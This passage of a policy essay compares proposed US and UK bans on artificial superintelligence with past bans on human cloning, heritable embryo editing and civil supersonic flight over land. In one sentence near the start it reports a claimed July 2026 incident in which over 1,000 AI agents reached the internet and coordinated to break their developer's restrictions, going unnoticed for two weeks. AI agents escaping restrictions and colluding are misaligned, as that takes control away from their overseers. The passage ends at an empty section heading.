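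The sponsors could accept most of this and reply that the bill is meant to catch current models. They argue that companies have already built systems they cannot control. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that Meta and OpenAI had promised to stop development if they could not operate their technology safely, and that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause if its models outpaced its safeguards. It presents the bill as a way to hold the companies to their word. It also describes a July 2026 incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents found a way onto the internet and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

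This is a reasonable argument for restricting current models, but it does not justify calling the measure a ban on superintelligence. Someone can support a ban on machines far beyond human ability without agreeing to outlaw the coding assistant they use. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs". Smaller medical models would be exempt from the pause because they fall below the 10²⁵ threshold. But the precursor rules depend on what a system can do, and a model good enough at biology to design new drugs may also be good enough to help with a biological weapon.

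According to the summary, the agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that it would not have to order the destruction of every model that had them. Removal is difficult in practice. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but this leaves the underlying skill in the weights, and the bill is concerned with what a model can do.

### Prison for reckless conduct

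Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, a person is generally reckless if they knowingly ignore a substantial and unjustifiable risk. An engineer who set out to build a better programming assistant, knowing it might turn out to be good at hacking, could be guilty without wanting that result.

A law that punished only intentional violations would be nearly useless, because developers do not choose most of a model's abilities one by one. They train it and then find out what it can do. Hardly anyone would intend to produce a forbidden characteristic, and a company could avoid liability by not testing its models thoroughly. Legislators punish recklessness in other dangerous activities for similar reasons. But a recklessness standard works poorly with definitions this loose, because engineers can only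 weigh the risk of breaking a rule if it is reasonably clear what the rule forbids. Tighter definitions would answer the objection better than requiring intent.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that some of the people most exposed to these penalties supported the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed it because he said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. Their endorsements show that the bill has some support within the industry, though they don't show what most employees think.

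### A domestic pause before an international agreement

The bill would require the new department and the State Department to pursue international agreements banning superintelligence. The September summary adds export controls and coordination with allies as ways to stop others from building it. The American pause would not depend on whether these efforts succeeded, so Chinese laboratories could continue while American ones waited for the department to hire its staff.

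Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory pause at home without an agreement abroad. According to Roll Call, he replied that no other industry is allowed to set its own rules based on how much risk it will tolerate. That is a good answer to companies that prefer voluntary commitments, but it doesn't address China. Sanders came closer to addressing China when he told Cappelletti that Ronald Reagan, an arch-conservative, had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, a communist. The comparison supports negotiating with a rival more than it supports pausing first, since Reagan kept building missiles during the negotiations.

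One could still defend the order the sponsors chose. A government that has already restrained its own companies may more easily convince others that it is serious. And if a single superintelligence anywhere could destroy everyone, not building one is worthwhile whatever a rival does. But the second argument supports the ban on superintelligence much more than the pause, which would also stop useful systems that fall well short of superintelligence.

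Some campaigners who share the sponsors' fears withheld full support. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the two legislators for pushing Congress to act but said his group wanted "a more measured approach". Three weeks earlier he had called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi.

### Casar's "skinny bill"

By November, Casar was calling for a narrower ban. The day after METR published its estimate, he posted "Ban RSI", short for recursive self-improvement. In an interview with the podcast *Machine Gods* released on 11 November, he proposed a "skinny bill" that would halt recursive self-improvement until people had "better control on the situation". According to Reason, he called it a priority for the new Congress and thought it might win some Republican support.

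He has some grounds for thinking so. A bill confined to recursive self-improvement would not need a new cabinet department, which would be hard to sell to Republicans because they generally want fewer departments. Companies could keep selling their existing models. The bill also sounds temporary, and voters in the Future of Life Institute's February poll preferred a rule against self-improving designs to a ban on superintelligence. Some Republicans have also supported binding rules on AI. Nathaniel Moran of Texas joined the Democrat Ted Lieu in introducing the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most advanced models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Casar will need Republican votes even if Democrats hold a majority, because most bills need 60 of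 the 100 senators to end debate and the president can veto what passes.

The proposal still lacks a definition of recursive self-improvement. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, but Schlangen found that the Act uses the term once and never defines it. Defining it as AI that designs, trains and tests its successor with no people involved would be fairly clear, but a company could evade the ban by having one employee approve each step. Defining it as AI that speeds up research would prevent this evasion, but the ban would then cover what laboratories already do.

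A short bill could therefore have very large effects. If METR's estimate is right, much of Anthropic's recent acceleration depends on using AI in research. Giving that up would be a deep commitment in the sense that Downs and his co-authors use. Republicans who worry about losing a race with China would have much the same reason to oppose the skinny bill as the full one, though they could no longer use the argument about bureaucracy.

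The narrower ban is better designed in one respect. It prohibits something companies do, so investigators could look for evidence in records, computer use and employees' testimony without having to settle whether a model outperforms humans in most domains.

### The data centre moratorium and other American bills

Sanders had earlier tried to restrict the data centers that AI needs. On 25 March 2026 he introduced *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026) in the U.S. Senate, which referred it to its commerce committee. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the bill with him. It would halt upgrades as well as new construction, and restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable laws to protect people from AI.

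Gizmodo reports that the moratorium would apply to any facility that develops or runs AI models at scale, and to other facilities with a peak load above 20 megawatts if they use high-performance server racks or liquid cooling. An Nvidia H100 chip needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, so 20 megawatts would power about 14,000 of them. That is near the bottom of Barnett's range for training a frontier model.

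Inspectors could enforce a moratorium on new data centres more easily than any of the later proposals, because building sites are visible and power companies know how much power they supply, whereas nobody can see from outside whether a model has learned to deceive. But the moratorium is a poor way to target superintelligence. Companies could still use existing data centres to train more capable models with better algorithms, while new facilities that would only run harmless services would be blocked.

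The bill combines many different aims. Its moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that, among other things, required government approval of AI systems before release and kept data centres from raising electricity prices or worsening climate change. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would create the approval system, but construction would still have to wait for the laws on energy and climate, which are unrelated to whether anyone can control AI.

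Hawley's bill would halt deployment only for developers who refused to take part in government testing. The text on congress.wiki gives the Energy Department 90 days to set up the testing programme and imposes a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation. Legisletter lists nationalisation, the most extreme measure in the bill, among the options the government would study. Even nationalisation would not amount to a ban, because a nationalised laboratory could still build superintelligence for the state.

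None of these bills has become law. Cappelletti wrote in September that the Sanders and Casar bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Any federal bill not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse when the current Congress ends. Its sponsors will then have to reintroduce it, and could fix the definitions when they do.

### The British bill

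Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill aims to prevent the development of superintelligence in the United Kingdom "and beyond", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the risk of human extinction from superintelligence, drafted the bill. Campaign groups often draft bills for sympathetic MPs, who have few staff of their own. The bill gave ControlAI a parliamentary debate to organise around, whatever happened to the bill afterwards.

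Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbench MP up to ten minutes to argue for introducing a bill. An opponent may speak for the same time, and the House then decides whether the bill can be introduced. MPs often let such bills through this stage without a vote because doing so commits them to nothing, so permission to introduce a bill is weak evidence that the Commons supports it. More than 70 MPs and peers, roughly one in twenty members of the two houses, signed a letter urging action, but they did not persuade the government.

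A private member's bill has little chance without the government's help. Pinsent Masons notes that such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time. The Commons debates them on a limited number of Fridays, and bills introduced under the Ten Minute Rule come behind those of MPs who won a place in an annual ballot. When time runs out on a Friday, a single MP can stop any remaining bill from going further that day by calling out "object", without making a speech. Sobel's bill has not become law. Its second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principles, was due on Friday 13 November 2026.

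A British ban would matter more than the country's share of the world's chips suggests, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Parliament can forbid people in Britain to work on superintelligence, and it can criminalize some of what British citizens do abroad. But it cannot stop Google from moving the work to California, so a British ban would need the support of an American one.

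## Human cloning and heritable gene editing

In July 2001 the House of Representatives voted to make cloning a human embryo a crime punishable by prison, after abortion opponents, feminists and environmentalists campaigned together. The Senate never agreed, and the United States still has no federal statute against cloning a person. Even so, nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. Scientists also asked one another to hold back from genetically editing embryos, but one of them went ahead. A clause in the annual US budget has kept the practice out of the country's clinics since late 2015.

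### Kristol, Rifkin and the campaign against cloning

In February 1997 the Roslin Institute, a Scottish research centre, announced that it had produced a cloned sheep, Dolly. Its scientists removed an egg's nucleus, which held nearly all its DNA, then used an electric pulse to fuse the egg with an udder cell from an adult ewe. The egg began to divide as if sperm had fertilised it, and a surrogate mother carried the embryo. Dolly was the only live lamb from 277 fused eggs.

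A human embryo made this way could have two uses. In reproductive cloning, scientists would place it in a womb, where it might become a baby. In research cloning, they would take stem cells from it after about five days in the hope of growing tissue that matched a patient, and this would destroy the embryo.

Jeremy Rifkin, who had fought the biotechnology industry from the left since the 1970s, wanted to ban both. The Foundation on Economic Trends' *Anti-Cloning Initiative* (2021) describes how his group recruited 64 progressive leaders, academics and activists to support that position. He and William Kristol, who edited the leading conservative magazine *The Weekly Standard*, wrote an article for the *Los Angeles Times* warning of "a commercial eugenics civilization". *Reason* quoted the phrase to attack it.

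The allies started from different premises. Many conservatives believed that an embryo is a person. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Embryo Cloning and Beyond* (2002), Rifkin feared eugenics run by biotechnology companies and worried about the health of the women who would have to supply millions of eggs. Anti-abortion groups saw the value of these arguments and, National Journal reported in 2002, played down their own role so that their new allies could approach liberal senators.

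This alliance worked together to support a bill. *Odd Mix of Activists Stands Together against Cloning* (Willing 2001) describes activists from both sides of the abortion debate lobbying for the same ban. A floor speech in the Congressional Record lists witnesses for the ban, including the feminist health writer Judy Norsigian and a spokesman for the Catholic bishops. Sanders and Bannon have not agreed on anything as specific as a bill.

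But the left was less committed to a ban than the list of witnesses suggests. Women's health groups split over research cloning, according to The Washington Post (2002), and The American Prospect's *Sins of Petition* disputed a press report that left and right had joined forces against all research cloning. Many left-wing groups wanted only a moratorium. The American Prospect found that when the Center for Genetics and Society organised a letter asking for one, it left Rifkin out because he supported a permanent ban. Some conservatives also had doubts about Rifkin. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *Cloning Politics Makes for Strange Bedfellows* (1998) warned that his hostility to technology and capitalism would overshadow the moral case against cloning.

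### Why the Senate passed nothing

Dave Weldon, a Florida Republican, introduced the bill, which set penalties of up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine for cloning an embryo for any purpose. The House passed it by 265 votes to 162. Every member who spoke of reproductive cloning opposed it, and the Women's Congressional Policy Institute's *House Votes to Ban Human Cloning* indicates that the disagreement was over cloning for research. Jim Greenwood, a Pennsylvania Republican, offered a substitute that would have banned cloning to produce babies but allowed it for research. The House rejected the substitute by 249 votes to 178, according to *Congress shuts door on cloning, but don’t lock it just yet*.

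Weldon's bill expired in the Senate, so he reintroduced it. The House passed it again on 27 February 2003, by 241 to 155 according to Voteview's *108th Congress > House > Vote 38*. Fewer members voted this time, and the share in favour fell only slightly, from 62 to 61 per cent.

In the Senate, Sam Brownback, a Kansas Republican, sponsored a ban like Weldon's, while the Democrats Dianne Feinstein and Edward Kennedy proposed to outlaw only reproductive cloning. Neither side had the 60 votes to end debate. About 70 companies, universities and associations had formed a lobby for the research, and they could point to patients with Parkinson's disease or diabetes who might benefit. After the 2001 vote, Coghill reported that the biotechnology industry had expected to do better in the Senate because senators had stopped a similar bill a few years earlier. Brownback came closest to a ban in June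 2002, when he tried to attach a cloning amendment to a bill on terrorism insurance. Russo explains in *Cloning ban delayed* that the Senate voted 65 to 31 to limit debate on the insurance bill, which shut out all unrelated amendments.

The obvious compromise was to ban only the implanting of cloned embryos, which everybody opposed. The coalition refused, partly for a practical reason. Leon Kass, a bioethicist who later chaired President George W. Bush's bioethics council, argued in *Preventing a Brave New World* that once laboratories produced cloned embryos, society would lose its best chance to control what followed. He had a point about enforcement, because a doctor could implant an embryo in private, and no court would order the woman to have an abortion. Barnett argues similarly that it is easier to stop the training of a dangerous AI model than to contain the model afterwards. Abortion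 opponents also had a moral objection, because a law that allowed laboratories to create cloned embryos but forbade anyone to implant them would in effect require the laboratories to destroy every one.

In 2007 Democrats, who by then controlled the House, proposed a ban on implanting cloned embryos that did not restrict research. They used a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, and the bill failed 204 to 213, with 182 Republicans against it (ProPublica, *House Vote 439*). Republicans had twice voted to outlaw all cloning, but most of them opposed this narrower ban, and both sides preferred having no law to accepting the other side's version.

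British experience suggests that Kass overestimated the danger of a narrower ban. In December 2001 Parliament made it a crime, with up to ten years in prison, to place a cloned embryo in a woman. The British regulator began licensing research cloning in 2004, and nobody has found a cloned embryo in a British womb since. But Britain had the advantage of a regulator that already licensed and inspected every fertility clinic. The United States had nothing comparable, which made a total ban look more necessary there.

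The Sanders and Casar bill runs a similar political risk. It would stop useful work well short of superintelligence to make the ban on superintelligence easier to enforce, which gives people who value that work a reason to oppose the whole bill. Weldon did win a smaller restriction in 2004, when Congress used a clause in a spending bill to stop the Patent Office from issuing patents on human organisms. Congress made the clause permanent in 2011.

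### The United Nations and national laws

The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the European Union, adopted the first binding international rule against human cloning in 1998. The protocol forbids any attempt to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead, and sets no condition for ending the ban. It lets each country define "human being". The Netherlands declared that the term covered only people who had been born, which left research cloning outside the ban. About two dozen states have ratified the protocol. Britain and Germany have not, because neither joined the parent convention. Britain found the convention too strict on embryo research, while Germany found it too lax in other respects.

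France and Germany asked the United Nations in 2001 for a worldwide treaty against reproductive cloning. No government defended it, but the United States, Costa Rica and the Vatican insisted that the treaty also ban cloning for research, which Britain, Belgium, China and others would not accept. In November 2003 a UN committee voted by 80 to 79 to postpone the question. Diplomats later gave up on a treaty, and on 8 March 2005 the General Assembly adopted a declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity", so a government that considers research cloning compatible with human dignity can still allow it. The declaration is not binding, and Britain announced at once that its research would continue.

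National laws went further. In 2004, France made reproductive cloning a "crime against the human species", punishable by up to 30 years in prison. In Japan and Canada, the maximum sentence is ten years. Dozens of other countries have bans, as do several American states, beginning with California in 1997. So although disagreement about research prevented a treaty, reproductive cloning is illegal in most of the places with the skill to attempt it.

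### Why nobody has cloned a child

Fox News' *Biotechnology Debates Reveal Political Fault Lines* reported that fertility doctors and members of the Raelians, a religious movement that believes extraterrestrials created humanity, promoted their human cloning plans at the National Academy of Sciences in Washington in August 2001. In December 2002, a company linked to the Raelians announced the birth of a cloned girl. The company never allowed a simple comparison of her DNA with the donor's, which would have shown whether she was a clone.

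The law probably deterred some doctors even in the United States. In 1998 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, said that any attempt to clone a person needed its permission and that it would refuse on safety grounds. Lawyers have questioned whether the FDA has that authority, but a clinic would have risked its business by challenging it.

Medical risk seems to matter more. Cloned animals often die in the womb or shortly after birth, and primates proved especially difficult to clone. In 2018, when a team in Shanghai cloned the first monkeys by Dolly's method, it put 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers and got two live infants. A doctor who tried the same with women would need a large group of volunteers, most of whom would miscarry or never become pregnant. The attempt would be hard to keep secret, and no respectable hospital would host it.

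Demand for human cloning is also weak. Infertile couples can use IVF or donors, and a clone of a dead child would be a different child with the same genes. People do pay around $50,000 to clone a pet dog, but parents seem to want something other than a copy when they have a baby. Professional norms discourage cloning too, since a scientist who cloned a child could expect to lose funding, colleagues and a career.

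No one can say how much each cause contributed, because they all favored the same outcome. In the terms that Downs and his co-authors use, however, giving up reproductive cloning was a shallow commitment, because governments and companies lost almost nothing by it. Research cloning was more valuable, but demand for it also weakened after 2006, when the Japanese biologist Shinya Yamanaka showed how to turn ordinary adult cells into something very similar to embryonic stem cells. Research cloning, the issue that had blocked a cloning ban in the Senate, became much less important within a few years, but by then few politicians were interested in cloning.

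### He Jiankui and the calls for a moratorium

Heritable editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that the resulting child can pass on to descendants. It became practical after 2012 with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. Biologists had voluntarily paused an earlier kind of genetic engineering before the 1975 Asilomar conference, and many hoped to do the same with heritable editing. In December 2015 an international summit in Washington, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences helped to organise, concluded that clinical use would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was broad social consensus. The Statement on Superintelligence set almost the same two conditions ten years later.

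The Chinese scientist He Jiankui went ahead anyway, and in November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV (Foong 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). He had tried to disable a gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent him from infecting his children by washing the sperm, so the experiment exposed the girls to unknown risks for very little benefit. A third edited child was born in 2019.

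Several American scientists knew of He's plans, but none raised a public alarm. The norm against heritable editing was strong enough to ruin his reputation afterwards but did not prevent the births. China's guidelines prohibited what he did but set no specific penalties, so a court convicted him of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2021 China made implanting an edited or cloned embryo a specific crime, with up to seven years in prison. The violation strengthened the ban, which was possible because the damage stopped with three children. A ban on superintelligence might not survive its first serious violation so easily. Since his release in 2022, He has returned to embryo editing and proposed laboratory work on a gene linked to Alzheimer's disease.

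In 2019 Eric Lander, a leading geneticist, and colleagues from several countries proposed a firmer measure in *Nature*, a five-year international moratorium on heritable gene editing. After the five years, according to BioEdge, any country could allow a use of the technology if it first gave public notice and took part in international discussion. The legal scholar Kerry Lynn Macintosh objected that waiting for a broad social consensus was the wrong response to a technology that could do much good. Governments never adopted the moratorium, which would have ended in 2024.

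Calls for a halt have since grown longer. In May 2025, three bodies representing gene therapy researchers and companies asked for ten years, and the ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) repeated the call that November because of new commercial plans. These groups have an interest in a halt, since a scandal over edited babies could damage the treatments they sell to patients who are already ill, but their case doesn't depend on that interest. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, argue that there is little medical need and that the dangers include mosaicism, in which only some of a child's cells carry the edit. Most couples at risk of passing on a disease can already have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one.

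The safety argument will weaken if the technique improves. In June 2026 a group led by Dieter Egli of Columbia University reported that it had changed single letters of DNA in human embryos fairly efficiently, using a method that avoids cutting through both strands. The Center for Genetics and Society notes that the preprint ends with a caveat about clinical use. In *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (2026), the biologist Paul Knoepfler called the work exciting and asked for a temporary moratorium. Researchers could end a moratorium that rests mainly on safety by making the technique safer, and Egli's group is making progress on that. People who object to designing children at all would still object to a perfectly safe edit.

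### A ban that Congress renews every year

The American restriction is a rider, a clause that Congress attaches to a spending bill. Congress first passed it in December 2015. The version now before Congress, for fiscal year 2027, forbids the FDA to spend money even on acknowledging an application for a trial in which researchers create or modify an embryo to include a heritable genetic change. It also requires the FDA to treat any such application as not received.

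That odd wording closes a loophole. Under ordinary American drug law, a company may begin a trial 30 days after the FDA receives its application unless the agency objects. If Congress had only stopped the FDA from reviewing these applications, the trials could have started by default. Because the FDA never officially receives an application, the 30 days never begin, and a company that went ahead would be running an illegal trial. The rider does not cover laboratory research. Privately funded scientists may edit embryos as long as nobody tries to start a pregnancy, according to a Bloomberg article reprinted by Jewish World Review.

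The clause has lasted eleven years even though Congress must renew it annually, while the permanent cloning ban never became law. Members of Congress rarely have to vote on the clause separately, and removing it takes political effort for a cause that sounds terrible in a campaign advertisement. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out of a draft, and the full committee put it back within weeks. In June 2026 the House passed the 2027 spending bill by 213 to 210, and Seed Today's *House Approves FY27 Agriculture Spending Bill* reports that the bill keeps the language on heritable editing.

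The Senate has not yet passed its own version, and current funding runs out on 11 December 2026. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) quotes a senator who expects another temporary extension until February or March. Such extensions normally keep existing riders, so the clause will probably survive into the new year. But it attracts little attention, so a few negotiators could drop it from a bill of many hundreds of pages. NPR (2025) reported that some observers think the Trump administration might loosen the rules, given its support for IVF and its dislike of regulation. Without the rider, the FDA could consider an application, though it could still refuse it.

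### The companies that want to edit embryos

Four American companies have recently announced that they want to edit embryos, and none has reported a pregnancy. WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil* reported in April 2026 that two had closed. Bootstrap Bio, which had planned human trials in Honduras in 2026 or 2027, stopped work in late 2025 because it could not find enough investors. Manhattan Genomics lasted about four months before its founders fell out, and one of them, Cathy Tie, returned the investors' money.

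Preventive, the best funded, launched in October 2025 with $30 million from backers including Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with his husband. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, argues in a statement quoted in *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* (Piquard, 2026) that editing could become one of the century's most important health technologies if it proves safe. Tie started the fourth company, Origin Genomics, in March 2026. The company says it will work only in the United States, under the supervision of an ethics board. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reported that it was still testing its technique on cells in September.

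The closures show how a ban on use can slow development without forbidding it. Investors have little reason to fund a treatment that no American clinic can legally offer, and $30 million is small compared with what investors put into AI. But Bootstrap Bio's failure can't be blamed on the law alone, because the technique is unproven and many investors would dislike the publicity.

Tie is also looking for a way around the rider. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, which is hostile to her work, says she points to state "Right to Try" laws. These let some patients use treatments that the FDA has not approved. A state cannot cancel a federal requirement, so a company that relied on such a law would depend on federal officials not enforcing the requirement against it.

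Going abroad is a more realistic route. The FDA also applies the rider to three-person IVF, which combines the parents' DNA with healthy mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, from another woman's egg. Britain permits the procedure under licence for women at risk of passing on mitochondrial disease. According to a STAT investigation that Emma McDonald Kennedy (2026) summarises for the Center for Genetics and Society, clinics in countries without regulation now routinely sell it to foreigners and promote it for uses well beyond preventing mitochondrial disease. Once a foreign clinic offered edited embryos, couples could travel for them in the same way, and the rider would not stop them from returning home pregnant.

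## Civil supersonic flight over land

In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States. Two years earlier, Congress had stopped funding an American supersonic airliner after environmentalists and critics of government spending campaigned against it together. An airliner cannot break the ban over a city in secret, whereas couples can travel abroad for a banned fertility treatment without the authorities noticing. The ban is still in force, but the FAA has proposed replacing it because it limits speed rather than noise, which was the actual harm.

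### The race with Concorde

President John F. Kennedy committed the government to a supersonic transport, or SST, in June 1963. Britain and France were already developing Concorde, and Pan American World Airways had just taken options on six. Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, in *The Supersonic Transport* (1974), compare the decision to the nuclear arms race. Officials seemed to realise that the aircraft was premature and would annoy people on the ground, but they saw no way to stay out of the competition. But Kennedy told Congress that stopping might be justified if engineers could not overcome technical problems, the economics were poor, or sonic booms disturbed the public too much.

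An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves, which merge on the way down and reach the ground as a loud bang, or sonic boom. The boom follows the aircraft for as long as it stays supersonic. According to *Quieting the Boom*, a history of NASA's sonic boom research, the affected strip is about a mile wide for every 1,000 feet of altitude. A 2,500-mile flight at 60,000 feet would therefore disturb people across about 150,000 square miles. Engineers measure a boom by its overpressure, the sudden rise above normal air pressure, in pounds per square foot (psf). Kennedy's proposal predicted that the public would accept 1 psf and compared 2.5 psf to close thunder or an explosion.

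### The tests over Oklahoma City

The FAA wanted to know how much exposure to sonic booms people would tolerate. Air Force jets had flown 87 supersonic missions over St Louis in 1961 and 1962, and about 35 per cent of the residents interviewed were annoyed. The agency planned a schedule closer to an airline's for Oklahoma City, where military jets flew over about eight times a day from February to July 1964 and produced 1,253 booms. University of Chicago researchers interviewed almost 3,000 adults three times each without revealing that the survey was about the booms.

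| Period in 1964 | Average boom under the flight path | Seriously annoyed | Could learn to live with eight booms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February to 19 April | 1.13 psf | 37% | over 90% |
| 20 April to 14 June | 1.23 psf | 44% | 81% |
| 15 June to 25 July | 1.60 psf | 56% | 73% |

*Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area* (Borsky, 1965) concluded that the overwhelming majority of people could learn to live with the booms. About a quarter could not, in a city where almost a third of residents had personal or family connections with aviation. The jets made no night flights. Because the booms got stronger as the months passed, the survey can't separate the effect of louder booms from the effect of longer exposure.

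Fewer than 5 per cent of residents complained to the FAA, but by Primack and von Hippel's count that was more than 15,000 people, almost 5,000 of whom claimed for damage such as broken glass and cracked plaster. The low rate is poor evidence of consent, because 70 per cent of the people interviewed didn't know where to complain and only 4 per cent thought complaining had a very good chance of helping. More than 40 per cent believed the booms had damaged their homes, though engineers found no significant damage in the houses they had fitted with instruments. The test cost just over $1 million and led to seven lawsuits, and the government never ran a similar one over another city.

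### Friedman, Galbraith and the end of the American airliner

William Shurcliff, a physicist who had worked at Harvard, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in March 1967 with the biologist John Edsall. He ran it from home in the evenings and addressed newsletters to about 4,000 members on a homemade machine. His handbook against supersonic airliners sold more than 100,000 copies.

Meanwhile, Boeing gave up the airliner's movable wings because the machinery was too heavy, and the FAA accepted an aircraft of 750,000 pounds, more than twice the original limit. Its booms would have averaged 2 psf while cruising and 3.5 psf while accelerating, well above the average in Oklahoma City. An official told the *New York Times*, "We are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom." Two reviews that President Richard Nixon ordered in 1969 were unfavourable, and one recommended ending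 the contracts. By then all three of Kennedy's grounds for stopping the program applied, but Nixon was not obliged to act on them and continued it.

In 1970 Laurence Moss, an engineer who had become disenchanted with the supersonic transport (SST) project while working at the Transportation Department, brought its opponents together in the Coalition Against the SST. Senator William Proxmire, a Wisconsin Democrat who made his name attacking wasteful spending, was a strong ally. With help from Senate staff, the coalition persuaded fifteen prominent economists to publish statements against the project. They included Milton Friedman, who wanted a much smaller government, and John Kenneth Galbraith, who wanted a larger one. When the Transportation Department sent members of Congress a map of the subcontracts their states could expect, the coalition replied with a map showing that taxpayers in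 all but a few states would pay more than they got back.

These allies didn't have to agree on a law, because those who feared for the ozone layer and those who disliked subsidies could both ask Congress to stop the funding. The coalition against cloning had a harder task because it needed both houses to pass a ban.

As late as 1969, Congress approved funding for the airliner by a wide margin. Environmentalists made the airliner an issue in the 1970 elections. That year the House approved the funding by only 176 to 172, and in December the Senate rejected it 52 to 41. The senators from Washington State, Boeing's home, controlled committees that handed out billions of dollars, and they called in every favour they could. An aide said afterwards that trading votes doesn't work once an issue has the whole country's attention. A compromise kept the project going until March 1971, when both houses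 voted to end it, the Senate by 51 to 46.

*The Great Boomdoggle*, a historian's paper on the campaign, argues that the sonic boom was the key to this victory. Primack and von Hippel think Congress withdrew its support mainly because money was short and the aircraft looked like a bad investment. The two explanations fit together, because many of the FAA's market forecasts assumed supersonic flights over land. If the public would not allow those, the airliner had little chance of paying for itself.

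The precedent is less encouraging for opponents of superintelligence than the breadth of the coalition suggests. The airliner depended on federal money, so its opponents could stop it by persuading Congress to withhold the money. AI companies raise their own money, so Congress would have to pass a law to stop them.

### A speed limit to prevent noise

Concorde could still fly to the United States after the American airliner was cancelled, so the FAA still needed a rule. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), its proposal to replace that rule, explains why the agency limited speed rather than boom strength in 1973. Researchers could not say how strong a boom people should have to accept, and nobody could monitor or control booms well enough to enforce a limit on them. The agency said it did not object to speed itself, but forbidding flight above Mach 1, the speed of sound,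 would immediately eliminate nearly all civil booms over the country.

The rule was very easy to enforce. An airliner's instruments record its speed, controllers follow it on radar, and thousands of people would hear the sonic boom if it broke the rule. There were also few aircraft to watch, since only 14 Concordes entered airline service. When the American airline Braniff flew Concordes between Washington and Dallas in 1979 and 1980, it kept them just below the speed of sound.

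Because the rule limited speed rather than sonic booms, it barred some harmless flights and allowed some harmful ones. Some of Concorde's shock waves travelled upwards, bent back towards the ground and reached the American coast while the aircraft was still over the ocean and obeying the rule. In 1978 the FAA therefore prohibited flights to or from American airports from causing a boom in the United States, even while outside the country.

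The speed limit also forbade flights that would have caused no boom on the ground. Sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground than in the cold air at cruising altitude, so shock waves bend upwards as they descend. If the aircraft is flying slower than the speed of sound at ground level, the waves turn back up before reaching the ground. In a standard atmosphere with no wind, sound travels at about 295 metres per second at cruising altitude and 340 at sea level, so an aircraft can reach about Mach 1.15 (340 ÷ 295) without a boom on the ground. NASA measured this effect, called Mach cutoff, in 1970, three years before the rule, by flying fighters at about Mach 1.1 over a 1,527-foot tower fitted with microphones.

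The FAA allowed for such discoveries by authorising supersonic test flights in isolated areas. But airlines couldn't carry passengers on a test permit, so even a manufacturer that built a quiet supersonic aircraft couldn't have sold it for use on American land routes.

### Why the ban lasted

The rule has lasted 53 years even though it is only an agency regulation, which an administration can change without Congress. The main reason seems to be weak demand. Moss told Congress that the planned American airliner would burn about twice as much fuel per seat-mile as a Boeing 747. Airlines remained free to fly supersonic over the oceans, but they mostly preferred larger, slower aircraft with cheaper seats, and no supersonic airliner has flown passengers since Concorde retired in 2003. The ban probably caused some of this weakness, though nobody can say how much. Without routes such as New York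 to Los Angeles, manufacturers had fewer sales to cover the cost of development.

The ban also covers only civil aircraft, so it exempts the military, which had the strongest reason to fly fast. The military was exempted even though, according to NASA, a series of 49 military flights, including 22 bomber missions over downtown Chicago in early 1965, led to 2,964 damage claims, of which the Air Force approved 1,442. Grounding American supersonic fighters while Soviet ones kept flying would have met much stronger resistance.

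The foreign supersonic airliners that worried Kennedy's officials had little commercial success. Congress stopped the American project without any agreement from rival countries. The Soviet Tu-144 then carried passengers for less than a year, and only the British and French national airlines bought Concordes. By stopping alone, the United States lost some prestige but probably saved money. Campaigners for a one-sided pause on AI could cite this, but only if they think the winner of the AI race would also end up with an expensive product and few customers. A state that built superintelligence first might gain a decisive military advantage, which nobody expected from Concorde.

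### The X-59, Boom Supersonic and the repeal

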